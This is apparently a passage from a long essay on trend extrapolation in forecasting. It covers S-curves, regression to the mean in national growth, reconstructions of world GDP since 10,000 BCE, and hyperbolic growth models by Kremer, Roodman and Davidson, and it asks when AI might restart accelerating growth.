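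The cost trend held up better than either forecast of quantity. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that costs fell for a fifteenth year in 2025. An 88% fall over 15 years is about 13% a year, a little faster than the 10% a year at which solar panels had been getting cheaper since 1980. For the same technology over much the same years, a forecast of no change was far too low for installations, a forecast of exponential growth was far too high for output, and extending the trend was about right for cost.

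### Why fast-growing countries slow down

A country's past growth rate is a poor predictor of its future growth. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared growth in income per person across decades from 1950 to 2010, for up to 142 countries. The correlation between one decade and the next ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, so past growth explained only 6% to 13% of the differences in growth between countries. Growth in the 1970s had no correlation with growth in the 2000s.

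This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. As a forecasting rule it looks like this:

forecast growth = average + *b* × (current growth − average)

Setting *b* to 1 assumes the country's current growth rate will continue, and setting *b* to 0 assumes growth will return to the average across countries. Pritchett and Summers estimate *b* at about 0.3 for the decade ahead. If countries average 2% growth and one of them is growing at 9%, the forecast for that country is 2 + 0.3 × 7, or about 4%.

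China's output was $8.9 trillion in 2013. If income per person kept growing at its recent 9.7% a year, output would reach $60 trillion in 2033. With the usual regression toward the mean, it would reach about $20 trillion. Pritchett and Summers explain why growth should slow: "Mainly, because that is what rapid growth does." China's growth has slowed since they wrote.

Booms last longer than slumps. For countries growing faster than average, *b* was 0.44, but even that implied growth of only about 5% a year for China over the following decade. Pritchett and Summers also tested whether growth is more persistent in larger countries. Leaving out China and India, they found that it was if anything less persistent.

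Extrapolating fast growth has led to some embarrassing forecasts. In 1961 Paul Samuelson wrote in his economics textbook that the Soviet Union had a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and in the late 1980s many people expected Japan to keep growing faster than everyone else. Forecasters also expected Africa's weak growth to continue, shortly before many African economies became some of the fastest-growing in the world. Pritchett and Summers conclude that forecasters have the burden of argument backwards. They think forecasters should expect regression to the mean by default, and anyone who expects unusual growth to continue should have to explain why.

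The steady growth of some rich countries is weaker evidence for extrapolating trends than it seems. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Denmark's grew 1.9% a year from 1890 to 1916, and extending that rate for another 94 years gives a forecast within about 1% of its actual income in 2010. But both countries were growing at close to the average rate, so regressing to the mean would have given nearly the same forecast. They are also rich today because their growth lasted, so choosing them as examples selects for trends that held. Argentina's growth did not last, but in 1890 it was about as rich as France or Germany, and a forecaster would have had little reason to leave it out.

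Technologies' rates of improvement have been steadier than countries' growth rates. Transistors improved quickly and milk production slowly for decades, and forecasts were more accurate when they used more of a technology's own history. Other technologies are therefore a better comparison for an AI trend than national growth rates are. The economists' baseline is harder to assess, because regression to the mean is a good reason to expect fast-growing countries to fall back towards the world's average growth, but not evidence about whether that average will change.

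### Why an S-curve is hard to spot early

Some trends flatten for good. Airspeed records rose for decades as each kind of engine improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. Jets replaced propellers in this way, but the record eventually stalled at about 3,500 km/h. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that going faster would have required another new kind of engine, and nobody had enough reason to pay for it. A forecaster could have predicted the plateau from engineering and economics, but would have had little basis for predicting it from the trend alone.

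United Nations forecasters made the opposite mistake. They were right that falling birth rates would level off, but they repeatedly expected it too soon. Alexander thinks that South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off last year and that Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

The timing is hard because an S-curve begins as a near-exact copy of an exponential. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. If it has a ceiling *L*, the standard S-curve is

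*x*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + (*L* − 1) · 2^(−*t*))

The table compares unlimited doubling with two S-curves that start at the same pace.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

At year 6 the three numbers are within about 6% of each other, but by year 14 the largest is 17 times the smallest. The growth rate on an S-curve is the starting rate multiplied by (1 − *x*/*L*), where *x* is the current level and *L* is the ceiling. A quantity at 6% of its ceiling is therefore growing only 6% more slowly than it did at first, and ordinary noise easily hides a slowdown of that size.

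Fitting an S-curve to the early data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true ceiling is 10,000, and the forecaster knows the starting value and starting pace exactly. If the measurement at year 6 is 5% too low, the ceiling will appear to be about 1,060, and if it is just 1% too high, there will appear to be no ceiling. Real forecasters also have to estimate the starting pace, which makes their estimate of the ceiling even less reliable. People who fit S-curves to AI data face the same difficulty. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) notes that the spread of products such as heat pumps and electric cars is also especially uncertain early on, when there are few data.

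The slowdown in an S-curve becomes obvious around the midpoint, when the percentage growth rate has halved and only one doubling remains. To spot it earlier, a forecaster needs information about the ceiling from a source other than the curve, as when an epidemiologist knows a city's population.

### Which trends are safest to extend?

Extrapolation is more reliable when the trend has a long record. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more years of data, up to 16 years, beyond which they had too few technologies for a good test. A trend is also safer if many independent people or companies keep it going. Growth in solar installations depended heavily on China, so new pricing rules there were enough to make installations fall. Pritchett and Summers similarly think that China's economic growth is more likely to break suddenly because so much depends on the discretion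 of one government.

Extending a trend is safer when it is far from any physical limit. Gambhir (2021) mentions shortages of materials and basic limits on efficiency as things that can stop costs from falling. Coal power, for example, has little left to improve. Fuel makes up about 40% of its cost, the price of coal has had no long-term trend in 150 years, and power stations already turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. But supposed limits can be wrong. Energy modellers assumed minimum costs for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them.

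A trend also continues only if whatever drives it can keep growing. Battery prices have fallen 28% with each doubling of total production, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, while production has grown 60% a year. At that pace, production doubles about every 18 months and prices fall 20% a year. If total production grew only 10% a year, prices would fall by less than 5% a year even though Wright's law still held, and a forecast that extended the earlier price trend would be badly wrong. An AI trend that relies on spending growing severalfold a year could slow in the same way if spending grew more slowly.

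Even a trend with all these advantages may look safer than it is, because researchers often study the trends that lasted. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which rules out products that failed early. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear power. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) cites nuclear reactors, whose costs rose, as evidence that technologies don't always get cheaper with experience.

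Removing those 13 was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it probably makes the forecasts look too accurate. Farmer and Lafond judged improvement from each technology's whole record, including the later years used to test their hindcasts. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled was therefore more likely to be left out. Nuclear power was one of the 13, and for several decades American forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three. The people making those forecasts could not have known that it would later be excluded.

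## How fast has the world economy grown over the long run?

Fast-growing countries tend to fall back towards the world's average growth rate, but that average has risen several hundredfold since people took up farming. De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) is one of the few reconstructions of world output that go back that far. All the growth rates in the table are calculated from his figures, except those in the last row. These are based on a 2020 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which David Roodman reports that output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

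| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.007% | 10,700 years | × 1.007 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 970 years | × 1.07 |
| 1–1000 | 0.06% | 1,070 years | × 1.07 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 680 years | × 1.1 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.27% | 260 years | × 1.3 |
| 1700–1800 | 0.56% | 120 years | × 1.8 |
| 1800–1900 | 1.2% | 60 years | × 3.2 |
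| 1900–1950 | 1.9% | 36 years | × 6.9 |
| 1950–1975 | 4.7% | 15 years | × 95 |
| 1975–2000 | 3.3% | 21 years | × 27 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years | × 38 |

From 10,000 BCE to 2000, world output grew about 28,000-fold. That is nearly 15 doublings, about six of which came after 1800. Growth sped up over time, but not steadily. It was slightly slower in the first thousand years CE than in the five thousand years before, and it has been slower since 1975 than in the quarter-century after 1950.

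### Where the numbers come from

Nobody measured world output for most of this time. The Romans took censuses, but systematic estimates of national income began in the 17th century at the earliest, according to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*. De Long therefore multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. He took the population figures from the economist Michael Kremer and the incomes since 1820 from Angus Maddison, who spent decades reconstructing past GDP.

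He estimated incomes before 1820 from population growth. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars, and he assumed that the same relationship had always held. His output series before 1820 therefore contains almost no information that isn't already in the population series.

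Maddison preferred to assume that incomes in Asia and Africa did not change between 1500 and 1820, while those in Western Europe rose 0.2% a year. Extending that approach further back means assuming that incomes were flat before 1500. This method and De Long's can give opposite answers about whether output rose or fell. Kremer's population figure is 36% higher for 1300 than for 1000, so if incomes were flat, output rose by 36% too. But population had stopped growing by 1200, which implies low incomes under De Long's method, and his output figure for 1300 is 9% lower than his figure for 1000.

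De Long's preferred series also multiplies total output growth since 1800 by about four to account for new kinds of goods, because roughly three-quarters of today's spending is on things that did not exist then. He called this factor somewhat arbitrary. The table leaves it out; including it would add about 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth since 1800.

Estimates of world output before 1500 depend on population figures, which come from very few sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two long-run output series that came close to best practice, De Long's and Maddison's. Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for his pre-1500 figures. Kremer used the same atlas for his figures back to 10,000 BCE, so his series and Maddison's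 are not independent. De Long noticed how closely the published population estimates agree, and warned that this doesn't mean they are correct, "just that they are the same".

One estimate for 5000 BCE is about eight times the others. If it were right and the rest of the series stayed the same, output would have doubled about every 1,400 years before 5000 BCE and about every 2,300 years from then until the year 1. Growth would have slowed over a period when the table shows it speeding up elevenfold.

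Emanuele Felice, in *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* (2016), also objects that Maddison-style comparisons assume cost-of-living differences between countries stayed fixed for centuries or even millennia. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* questions the whole project, because people in the ancient world exchanged only a tiny fraction of goods and services for money. When Equitable Growth reprinted De Long's paper in 2014, he wrote that it was time to update it. Modern series still use the same kind of splicing. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* takes World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them backwards with growth rates from Maddison's data and its successor.

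Still, even large errors in the data would not change the conclusion that growth before industrialization averaged less than a tenth of a percent a year. De Long's figures imply that output doubled about every 1,300 years on average between 10,000 BCE and 1800. That average would be about 970 years if his starting figure were ten times too high, and about 2,100 if it were ten times too low. But the data can't establish how growth changed from one millennium to the next.

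### What counts as rapid growth?

The world economy has sustained growth of 3% a year only since about 1950. At that rate, output grows 19-fold in a century. Output grew by about three-quarters in the 18th century, the fastest-growing century before the industrial age, and tripled in the 19th. A forecast of 3% growth to 2100 is conservative compared with the growth people alive today have seen, but given the longer record, it is a prediction that an extraordinary period will last.

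Explosive growth, at 30% a year, would be more than six times the growth rate of 1950–1975, the fastest period in the table. At that rate, output would double in 2.6 years.

Forecasts that sound much milder also imply growth outside the historical range. AI forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes in full. World output must double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, four times the 1950–1975 rate and about twice the pace of China's boom. Christiano's takeoff is slow only compared with one in which no four-year doubling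 comes first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, and moderate if it took months or years.

Growth could also change very suddenly and still meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a world where AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and AI's output triples every year. If human output is constant and AI's output starts at just over 1% of it, total output grows by 2% in the first year, which is not unusual, then by 7%, 20% and 50% in the next three years, and doubles in the fifth. Total output almost doubles over the first four years, so even slight growth in human output would make this a slow takeoff.

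In Tom Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the model, compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual from one millimetre to the next but steep overall.

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff is based on the idea that each faster doubling of world output should follow one that took no more than four times as long. AI Impacts looked for exceptions in history and found one between 4000 and 3000 BCE, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the start of farming. The industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this test. Those two early periods have the worst data, so the exceptions are weak evidence that the world economy has ever jumped to a faster growth rate without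 warning.

### One accelerating curve, or several eras?

On one reading of the record, growth has always sped up as the economy got bigger. A simple formula for this is

*g* = *s* · *Y*^*B*

where *g* is the growth rate, *Y* is output, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* fits De Long's data with a *B* of between 0.5 and 0.75. Each doubling then takes about 60 to 70% as long as the last.

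In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano uses the same data to list how many years each doubling of output has taken since the year 1: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. He thinks rapid acceleration is fairly common, because about half of history falls in the accelerations around the agricultural and industrial revolutions when history is measured in doublings instead of years. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the industrial revolution looks almost perfectly on trend when plotted this way, though it calls the analysis very crude.

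A growth curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output from 1 to 1973 with a simple hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster towards infinity at a fixed date. The formula for output in billions of dollars is 227,906/(1987 − *t*), where *t* is the year. It accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the data, but it gives infinite output in 1987, fourteen years after the data end. The paper's preferred model for output is a different hyperbola. The simple hyperbola fits so closely partly because the fit uses dollars rather than their logarithms, which gives the much larger figures of the 20th century far more weight than the rest of history.

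The rival reading is that history consists of a few eras, each with its own roughly steady growth rate. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) was the first paper to model world output this way. His preferred version has three eras. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the underlying doubling time under industry is 6.3 years. The formula allows both sharp and gradual transitions. The change to farming is sharp in this model, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, and the change to industry is very gradual, because industry and farming helped each other.

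Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, but it should fit better because it has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has two or three. Hanson also ran a fairer test, forecasting 20th-century growth using only figures up to 1900. A simpler version of the model, which adds four exponentials together, forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the version he prefers forecast 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold, including the allowance for new goods.

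The preferred version has not fit later growth well either. It has the industrial part of the economy overtaking the older part in 2020, when it implies growth of nearly 6% a year. Actual growth in the 2010s was 3.2%, or about 4% with the allowance for new goods.

Hanson also asked what another era would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. In his preferred model, each transition shortened the doubling time by a factor of 150 to 240, and another change of that size would give an economy that doubles every one to three weeks. In the abstract of the later version, he says only that the evidence "weakly suggests" such an era within a century. The timing is even less certain. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996, both before he revised the paper. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067 or 2075.

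### The Garfinkel debate

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence for the claim, which Kremer made famous, that from the start of farming until the 20th century the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. His main objection is to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The better-grounded archaeological data he looked at, if anything, counted slightly against the claim. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend does.

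He objects to the fit because growth before industrialization doesn't clearly accelerate, even if one trusts the numbers. When he estimated *B* from population figures up to 1700, he got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. The range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, but most of it is positive, so the data don't rule out acceleration.

Christiano, replying under the post, agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show much. In De Long's series, underestimating output in the year 1 by a factor of two would be enough to make a slowdown look like an acceleration. The series has output doubling every 1,770 years on average from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and every 900 years from then until 1500. If true output in the year 1 was 1.5 times the estimate, the doubling times become 1,610 and 1,390 years. If it was twice the estimate, they become 1,510 and 2,260 years.

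He did not accept that this favours separate eras. A model with several eras has more adjustable parameters, so it should have to fit the data much better to be equally credible. And from 1500 onwards, where the data are best, growth rose in every row of the table until 1975, which looks more like continuous acceleration than a jump from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, a one-off event, probably also raised population after 1500.

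Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, that *B* is exactly 1. Rejecting that claim does not rule out acceleration, because with any *B* above zero, doubling times still shrink and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 for output since 10,000 BCE.

He is right about the mathematics, but the reply doesn't improve the data, which he admitted are very bad. He also found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. The curve Roodman fitted to history underestimates growth in the 19th century and overestimates it since 1990, which is some evidence that growth has not followed a single smooth process.

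The recent slowdown is the hardest fact to reconcile with the hyperbolic curve, because it comes from the best data. A commenter under *Hyperbolic growth* noted that output had doubled three times since 1965 while growth fell from about 6% a year to 3.5%. Growth had always risen over three doublings before, so the commenter suggested that it may already have peaked. The fall was probably smaller, since the 6% matches De Long's series with new goods included, and without them growth in the late 1960s was about 5%. Even so, growth fell when the curve predicted a steep rise.

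Slower population growth may be part of the reason. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) suggests that population had to stop following its accelerating curve once the date at which the curve would reach infinity was only about a human lifetime away. Christiano still thinks acceleration will probably resume, and he considers it more speculative to extend a few decades of slow growth indefinitely. He says that living through a trend only makes extending it "feel more like common sense".

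### Can one model cover all of history?

Both sides of this debate assume that a formula with a few constants can describe ten thousand years of growth. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) doubt that data can settle such questions. They cite the long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil took much of the data for his account of accelerating progress from Modis, who thinks the same history may be the middle of an S-curve. Both approaches have produced bad forecasts. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

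An S-curve suits something with a built-in maximum, such as the share of people online. Fisher and Severini argue that applying one to the whole of history assumes what it is supposed to explain, and they hold exponential curves to the same standard. They conclude that people who expect AI to transform society have a lot to justify, because they must assume, among other things, that the historical process works in much the same way over very long periods.

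That conclusion seems too one-sided. Someone who extends 3% growth to 2100 also assumes the process will keep working as it has, and starting the data in 1950 is as much a choice as starting them in 10,000 BCE. Fisher and Severini themselves describe steady growth as a world in which new ideas happen to keep pace with new bottlenecks, and they give no reason to think this balance is the natural state.

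Karnofsky argues that his case doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, his best guess is that the data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously. He adds that if better data showed separate eras instead, the world economy would still have moved to a much faster pace of growth at least once, and it would be fair to ask whether it could do so again. He grants that separate eras would make his argument somewhat weaker.

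It would weaken the argument about timing most. A single curve can be extrapolated to a date, however unreliable, but two past jumps give almost no idea of when to expect a third. The jumps still make it hard to treat steady growth as a law. Christiano summarized the historical evidence on another acceleration as "maybe, maybe not", and he considered even that a large change from assuming that the future will be like the recent past.

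## What does extending the history of world output predict?

A hyperbolic growth curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In the best-known example, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. That date has just passed, with world population at about 8.3 billion.

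The exact date was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Cohen adds that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also didn't expect the world to end. According to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), he thought social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat", controlling population much as a thermostat controls temperature.

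The curve itself was serious. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, describes how the three researchers fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the years 0 and 1958. In slightly simplified form, it is

population = *C* / (*T* − *t*)

where *t* is the year, *T* is doomsday and *C* is a constant. Population doubles whenever the time left halves. The curve passed through about 2.7 billion in 1960, with 67 years to go, so it reached 5.4 billion in 1993 and almost 11 billion in 2010.

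This forecast did well for more than thirty years. In 1987 the cybernetics researcher Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and Willms notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. It fell behind soon afterwards, in the 1990s according to Shendruk (2026), *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, and around 2000 according to *End of the world in 2026?*. By 2010 there were about 7 billion people, about 4 billion fewer than the curve predicted.

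Population growth had fallen below the curve's growth rate by 1980, more than a decade before total population fell below the curve. The curve's growth rate is 1/(*T* − *t*), which was 1.7% in 1968 and 2.1% in 1980. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Anyone who checked only total population would have thought the forecast was on track long after the process behind it had changed.

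### Roodman's model

Population leaves out the fact that people have become richer. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar curve to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out a small constant, his model is the formula for accelerating growth with random shocks added:

growth rate = *s* · *Y*^*B* + random shock

*Y* is again output. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, for example from 3% to 4.4%.

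The shocks stand for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects last because a plague that lowers output also lowers the growth rate, which delays later growth. Roodman simulated twenty histories that all began with the output of 10,000 BCE. Output reached infinity before 3000 BCE in one of them and had not reached it by 5000 CE in others. Actual output fits the simulations closely, staying mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles.

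Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. But starting from output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite in the model is about 1 in 10^69. This is not a sensible probability for the real world, because it leaves out the chance that the fitted equation is wrong.

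The table gives the median date when Roodman changed the data.

| Data | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|
| Preferred version: output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
| Older output figures lowered, the oldest by 63% | 2050 |
| Older output figures raised, the oldest by 170% | 2043 |
| Output since 1 million BCE | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 instead of one per decade | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |
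| Preferred version, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| De Long's output figures, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |

Errors in the ancient data hardly affect the predicted date, though they matter a great deal for whether growth accelerated smoothly. Roodman's treatment of the recent past matters more for the date. His model put infinite output 31 years away using data up to 2000, and still 28 years away using data up to 2019. The remaining time fell by only three years over those nineteen because growth was much slower than the model predicted. Using De Long's figures in 2000 would have given a median date that has already passed.

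The model also gives strange results on some other data. When it is fitted to output per person, the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE. When it is fitted to output over the past million years, it gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman explains the second result by arguing that people could not easily share ideas before they had language, so growth followed different rules. That is reasonable, but it implies that the rules can change, and they may have changed again in the past 150 years.

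Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model is being applied outside the conditions in which it works, and he names three things it leaves out: new inventions take time to spread, people adjust how much they save and invest as circumstances change, and production uses up energy and natural resources. The slow spread of inventions would prevent infinite output but not an enormous increase. Resource depletion could reverse growth. When he added natural resources that growth depletes to a related model, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed.

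He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that output might one day spike or plunge. This claim is far weaker than a forecast for 2047, because it allows for either outcome and rules out little except confidence in steady growth.

### Why 2047 is too early

A short calculation shows where the date comes from. Ignore the shocks and write *g* for the growth rate, so that *g* = *s* · *Y*^*B*. If output rises by 1%, *g* rises by about *B* percent. Output grows at rate *g*, so the growth rate itself grows at rate *B* · *g*:

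d*g*/d*t* = *B* · *g*²

Dividing both sides by −*g*² gives

d(1/*g*)/d*t* = −*B*

So 1/*g* falls by *B* every year. Growth becomes infinite when 1/*g* reaches zero, which takes 1/(*B* · *g*) years.

If growth is 3%, 1/*g* is 33.3. With *B* at 0.55, 1/*g* reaches zero in about 61 years, or around 2080 starting from 2019. For output to become infinite in 2047, only 28 years after 2019, initial growth would have to be about 6.5%. The world economy actually grew at 3% to 4% in 2019, so the model starts from roughly double the true rate.

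| Growth in 2019 | Years to infinity | Year of infinity | Year growth passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 28 | 2047 | 2041 |
| 3.5% | 52 | 2071 | 2065 |
| 3% | 61 | 2080 | 2074 |
| 2% | 91 | 2110 | 2104 |

The model starts too high because it calculates growth from the size of the economy without using its recent growth rate. Output in 2019 was far larger than at any earlier time, so the formula implies far faster growth too.

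Davidson (2021) examined this problem in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Roodman's full model, shocks included, gives a median growth rate of 7% for 2020 and a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth (above 30%). When Davidson started the model from 3.5% growth instead, the median date moved to about 2075, and starting from 2% moved it to about 2110. These dates are close to those in the table, which leaves out the shocks. The 3.5% start is the fairer correction because the model describes world output, and 2% is closer to growth in the richest countries.

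A small error in the starting growth rate has such a large effect because the early stages of acceleration are the slowest. Under the formula above, growth takes 65 years to rise from 2% to 7% but 18 years to rise from 7% to 24%, though both are increases by a factor of about 3.5. A model that starts at 7% instead of 2% therefore leaves out 65 years of acceleration.

The slowdown since 1970 is a more serious failure of Roodman's model than the one from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, even though it has been shorter. In the model, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Davidson points out that output rose only 1.7-fold during the earlier slowdown, but has risen 5.4-fold since 1970 without growth speeding up. This weakens the argument that recent growth has just been unlucky and will return to the curve behind the 2047 projection, even though earlier slowdowns did end.

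Davidson also built a model that starts from the current growth rate. He recorded how growth had changed each time output rose by 60%, picked one of these past changes at random, applied it to today's growth, and repeated the process. The median date for explosive growth was 2082, but the 80% range ran from 2035 to 2870, which is too wide to be of much use in predicting a date. Giving more weight to recent data moved the median to 2093 and left a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens. He thinks this model probably overcorrects, since growth might partly return to its older path.

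The result also depends on including the centuries before industrialization. When Davidson refitted Roodman's original model to shorter records, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 was above 50% only if the data began in 1300 or earlier. Starting in 1600 gives a later date for explosive growth, and starting in 1950 gives a forecast of slowing growth.

### More people, more ideas

Whether to extend the long record depends partly on why growth accelerated. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people.

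Ideas matter so much in this story because any number of people can use the same one. Two farmers can't use the same plough at the same time, but both can rotate their crops. A world with twice as many farmers, fields and ploughs would produce about twice as much food with the same knowledge. If knowledge improved as well, output would more than double.

In Roodman's simple example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. A generation later, investment has raised all four inputs to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation it adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input reaches 6 and output reaches 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in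 the second.

Kremer assumed that, for most of history, extra output supported more people at about the same standard of living. Population then grows in line with output, and the loop produces the same kind of curve that von Foerster used. Using population figures up to 1960, Kremer estimated a *B* of 1.22, meaning growth more than doubled whenever population did.

He also found a natural experiment in five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia and its connected lands, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island (a small island near Tasmania). If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most people at the start should have had the most advanced technology by 1500. Davidson reports that the ranking by initial population exactly matched the ranking by technology, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance.

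This is better evidence than another curve fitted to the same doubtful population figures, but five cases can't rule out other causes. Davidson mentions that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. A large and fertile region could both support more people at the start and make farming easier to invent, even if population had no effect on ideas.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

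Since about 1880, people in developed countries have had fewer children as they have become richer. This change, the demographic transition, later spread to most of the world. Roodman cites United Nations figures in which the average woman had 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Extra output now mostly makes people richer and better educated. It no longer increases their number, so one step in Kremer's loop no longer occurs.

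This would explain why population stopped following von Foerster's curve. It also fits the timing of changes in economic growth. Growth in income per person in the leading economies sped up before 1900 and has been roughly constant since. Growth in world output kept speeding up for a few more decades, partly because poorer countries were catching up.

Davidson thinks semi-endogenous growth models best explain the steady growth of the past century. In these models, each 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last. A constant number of researchers would therefore produce slower and slower growth, and growth has stayed steady only because the number of researchers kept rising. Much of that rise can't continue. One analysis Davidson cites attributes 58% of American growth since 1950 to a growing share of people working in research, and another 20% to better education. The share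 of people doing research can't exceed 100%, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century.

These theories predict that growth will slow unless a new source of research effort appears. One projection based on them has income per person growing only 0.45% a year on average to 2100. This conflicts with the view of economists who treat growth of 2 or 3% as the cautious forecast. The record since 1900 supports their forecast, but the theory Davidson finds most convincing implies that this record depended on conditions that are ending.

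A competing explanation for the end of acceleration is that research became much harder in the 20th century. If growth stopped accelerating for lack of extra people, AI workers could take their place, but if research is running out of useful things to discover, adding workers might not help much.

### When would AI restart it?

A little algebra helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose that

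*Y* = *A* · *X*^*r*

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology and *X* is the amount of all the inputs that an economy can get more of by investing its output. The exponent *r* measures how much output depends on those inputs. If an economy doubles the total it has ever invested, *X* doubles, ignoring wear and tear. Technology rises by less if new ideas are getting harder to find. Say it rises by a factor of 2^*q*. Output then rises by a factor of 2^(*r* + *q*), so growth accelerates if

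*r* + *q* > 1

In that case, doubling total investment more than doubles output, and the next doubling takes less time. This is a condition from Davidson's report, rearranged.

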